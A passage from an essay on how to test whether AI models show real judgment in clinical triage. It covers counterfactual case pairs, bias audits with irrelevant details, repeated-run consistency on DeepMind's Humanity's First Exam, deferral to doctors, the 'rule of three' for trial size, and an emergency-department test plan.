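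That looks very much like a shortcut, though the figures probably overstate how often it would cause errors in practice. Chen and colleagues kept only cases where the two diseases had been almost equally likely, and language models wrote the altered versions. Physicians approved 96 percent of a sample of the pairs, but the main results compare only models. Without physicians' scores on the same pairs, it is hard to say how bad 15.8 percent is.

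*Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 study, reversed the exercise by having six models make a small change to a medical case so that a different, specified answer became correct. They succeeded in 228 of 900 attempts. In 57 percent of the failures, the change was plausible but didn't shift the answer far enough, and in 26 percent the model changed more than it needed to. This test adds to ordinary pairs because a model can choose an answer without knowing which fact would overturn it. People might find the task hard too.

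### New cases and irrelevant details

A test's questions and answers may have been in a model's training data, so Millière and Buckner recommend new test material. But a newly written case can still closely resemble thousands of old ones, so success on it rules out a memorised answer without showing that the model can handle anything unfamiliar.

A more demanding test is to control what the model learns from. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which researchers trained models only on sentences where the verb comes right next to its subject. The models still matched verbs to subjects correctly when many words separated them. Retraining a leading model for each such test would be too expensive. A cheaper version is to pick something that happened after training ended, such as the discovery of a drug's side effect, explain it in the prompt, and see whether the model takes it into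 account in cases where it matters.

Testers can also add a detail that shouldn't matter and see whether the answer changes. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues did this in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), using ten openly available models to assign children in an emergency department to one of five levels of urgency. They ran 352 real cases unchanged, then again with one extra line about, for example, the child's ethnicity or the family's insurance. They told the models in the prompt to ignore such details. GPT-OSS-120B kept its original answer after only 47 percent of the demographic additions. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, kept its answer after 81 percent of them, and after 95 percent once the researchers had trained it further on triage cases.

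A model could get a perfect score here by ignoring every addition, so the researchers also added facts that should change the answer. When they added that the child was having a seizure, the further-trained model moved every case to a more urgent level.

Adding any line at all may have caused some of the changes, so a meaningless extra line would have been a useful control. Before its extra training, Qwen2.5-7B changed 19 percent of its answers when the line said that the family spoke English, and 26 percent when it said that they needed an interpreter. The direction of the changes is more informative, because the English line mostly made the model treat the child as less urgent and the interpreter line mostly did the opposite. Even with the control, this kind of test finds only the biases that somebody thought to look for.

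### Repeated runs and Humanity's First Exam

Models can give different answers to the same question, so a single right answer may be luck. Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* in November 2026 to measure how consistently models answer simple questions. The test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. One family starts with a picture of coffee mugs, and the model must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The other three prompts in a family change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

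Under the main measure, family pass⁴, a model gets credit for a family of prompts only if every answer is right. It must get 16 out of 16, on four attempts at each of the family's four related prompts. DeepMind tested 18 models. The best five were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single attempt, and given four tries they could solve every family, but they averaged 85.8 percent on family pass⁴. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6 percent.

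The drop is smaller than it would be if mistakes fell at random. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 percent of the time on a single attempt, and 0.978¹⁶ is about 0.70, so random mistakes would have spoiled 30 percent of its families. They spoiled only 7.6 percent, so its mistakes were concentrated in a few families. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) warns that a model with 96 to 98 percent accuracy can fail most multi-step tasks because small errors compound. If errors were random, a model with 97 percent accuracy would start to fail most tasks at about 23 steps. But if errors are concentrated, an agent may get through hundreds of steps of a kind it handles well, then fail repeatedly on a kind it doesn't.

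The exam provides little evidence about judgment. Visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging their positions, account for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Only four of the 136 families, or 16 prompts, are classified as "commonsense and physical reasoning". DeepMind kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The scores therefore probably understate how reliable models are on simple questions in general.

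A system can also be consistent without having any judgment, like the one that always says "indigestion". In the triage study, GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in all five runs of every case, partly because the researchers had turned off random word choice. It was still one of the models most swayed by irrelevant details.

### Knowing when to ask

A system that makes mistakes can still be safe if it hands the cases it is likely to get wrong to a person. The system that was right 92 percent of the time made 80 mistakes in 1,000 cases. Suppose it passes 100 of those cases to a doctor. If it picks them at random, they will include about 8 of the 80 mistakes, and its error rate on the other 900 cases will still be about 8 percent. If it is good at recognising where it might be wrong, the 100 cases might include 60 of the mistakes, leaving 20 in the other 900, or 2.2 percent. Testers need to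 report how many cases the system passed on as well as its error rate on the rest, because a system could avoid all mistakes by passing on every case.

Sometimes the right response to a case is to ask for more information. To check whether a model does this, a tester can leave out the decisive fact, for instance by mentioning a child's rash but not whether it fades, and see whether the model asks for it. The tester can also run the same case with the fact included, to see whether the model asks only when it needs to.

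Neither test catches the mistakes a model makes without any sign of doubt. Dennett's robot R1 would not have asked for help with the wagon, because it detected no problem. Errors in the cases that the model kept and answered confidently are therefore worth examining separately, since nobody will be checking those cases.

### Whether the model uses the fact

A model could pass all these tests by relying on something correlated with the decisive fact instead of the fact itself. Researchers can sometimes check for this by changing the internal activity that represents the fact and seeing whether the model's answer changes. Finding the fact in that activity isn't enough, because a model can contain information that doesn't affect its answers, as in the experiment by Li, Krishnan and Padman.

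For the child with the rash, an experiment could go like this:

1. Run the model on both descriptions and record its internal activity.
2. Find the part of the activity that differs depending on whether the rash fades.
3. Copy that part from the urgent case into a run of the less urgent one.
4. See whether the answer changes to "urgent".
5. Do the same with an irrelevant difference, such as the colour of the child's coat, which should leave the answer alone.

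A positive result would rule out coincidence as the reason the model got this pair right. It wouldn't show that the model gives the fact the right weight, or that it uses other warning signs the same way. If researchers found that one mechanism handled many different warning signs, they would have some reason, hard to get from test scores alone, to expect good answers about untested signs. A hospital usually can't do this kind of analysis itself, because it requires access to the model's weights, which most leading developers don't provide.

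### Trials, and how many cases are enough

Written cases leave out much of the work, so the model eventually has to be tested on real cases. In a prospective trial, researchers decide what to measure, then follow new patients and compare the results with those of the people who now make the decision. The Nairobi study was roughly this kind of trial. Such a trial can rule out that a model does well only on tidy descriptions. But when staff see the model's advice, the trial measures the staff and the model together, and good staff may hide the model's poor judgment by ignoring its bad advice.

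Trials are also weak at finding rare failures. A system that fails at a rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n independent cases without failing. For a failure rate of 1 percent and 300 cases, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Statisticians commonly use 5 percent as the cut-off, which gives the "rule of three": after n cases with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent therefore takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

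The test cases have to be independent, so asking one question 300 times, or writing 300 versions of ten scenarios, doesn't count as 300 cases. A new version of the model may behave differently, so strictly speaking the count starts again with every update.

The rule also applies separately to each kind of case. A random sample of 300 patients with chest pain would include only about 15 heart attacks, so a system that got all 300 patients right could still miss almost one heart attack in five. To include 300 heart attacks, the trial would need about 6,000 patients. Specially written cases test atypical situations much more quickly, but they include only the situations their writers imagined.

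### Two objections

These tests may seem unfair to machines, since nobody makes a nurse answer the same question 16 times before letting her work. People would do badly on some of the tests. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt at *Humanity's First Exam*, below the scores of the five best models, although the figure seems to cover only the starting questions. The objection is right that a model shouldn't be required to catch every emergency if nurses miss some, and testers should give nurses the same pairs.

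But there are reasons to test a model more than a nurse. When someone passes a nursing exam, we can infer a lot that the exam didn't cover, such as that she will notice if a child in the waiting room turns blue, because we know what people are like. That inference is much less safe for models, since some that can do advanced mathematics have also proposed moving sand in a funnel with an open bottom. A model's blind spot also affects more patients than a nurse's, because it is present in every hospital that uses the model.

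Another objection is that only reliable behaviour matters, and whether it comes from judgment is a question for philosophers. For a patient this is surely right. Ned Block's machine, which looks up every reply in a giant table, would triage well if the table covered every patient correctly. But calling a system reliable is partly a prediction about cases that haven't come up yet, so evidence about how it reaches its answers matters. A long record of success is enough if the cases hardly vary and conditions stay the same, as with sorting standard forms, but in an emergency department a new virus can change what a cough means within weeks.

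### A test plan for emergency triage

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model can do what triage nurses do now and decide which children need a doctor immediately and which can wait. The hospital first needs a standard for the right answer. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) uses the urgency level the triage nurse chose. This is convenient, but it measures agreement with the nurse, so a model loses marks whenever it corrects a nurse's mistake. It would be better to have several doctors who don't know what the nurse or the model said review what each child turned out to have and agree on what the child needed on arrival.

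Experienced staff would then write 300 pairs based on recent patients, without consulting a model, and keep them unpublished. Each pair would have versions with an irrelevant detail, with a meaningless extra line, and with the decisive fact missing. The model would answer every version five times, using the settings the hospital plans to use. Nurses would answer them too, but no nurse would see two versions of the same case. Some cases should reveal the information gradually, as happens with real patients. The title of *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) describes the failure to look for.

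If the model does well, it would next rate real children as they arrive, without the staff seeing its ratings. If the hospital sees 100 children a day and five of them need a doctor immediately, it would take 60 days to collect 300 emergencies. That is enough to rule out a miss rate above 1 percent if the model missed none. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent would take 600 days, so several hospitals would have to share the work. Nurses would see the ratings only after this stage, on randomly chosen shifts, so that the hospital could compare the children's outcomes with and without the model.

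The hospital should write down in advance how it will interpret the results:

| Test | Counts for judgment | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Its rating changes with the decisive fact at least as often as the nurses' ratings do | It rates both children urgent, or neither |
| Irrelevant details | They change its rating no more than a meaningless line does | Insurance or language moves the rating in a consistent direction |
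| Repeated runs | It gives the right rating every time | It rates the same child urgent on some runs only |
| Missing fact | It asks about the rash, and doesn't ask when it already knows | It gives a rating without asking, or asks about everything |
| A new danger, explained in the prompt | It recognises the danger in a case that doesn't name it | It follows the usual pattern for those symptoms |
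| Real arrivals | It misses no more emergencies than the nurses, including among unusual cases | Its misses are concentrated in one kind of unusual case |

The results might be mixed. A model that passes every written test but misses real emergencies probably depends on someone else to notice what belongs in the description. The hospital would then have reason to keep the nurse, and perhaps to let the model check her notes. A model could also fail on the pairs but catch emergencies that tired nurses miss. The hospital might reasonably use it as an extra alarm, provided that nobody takes the absence of an alarm as a sign that a child can wait.
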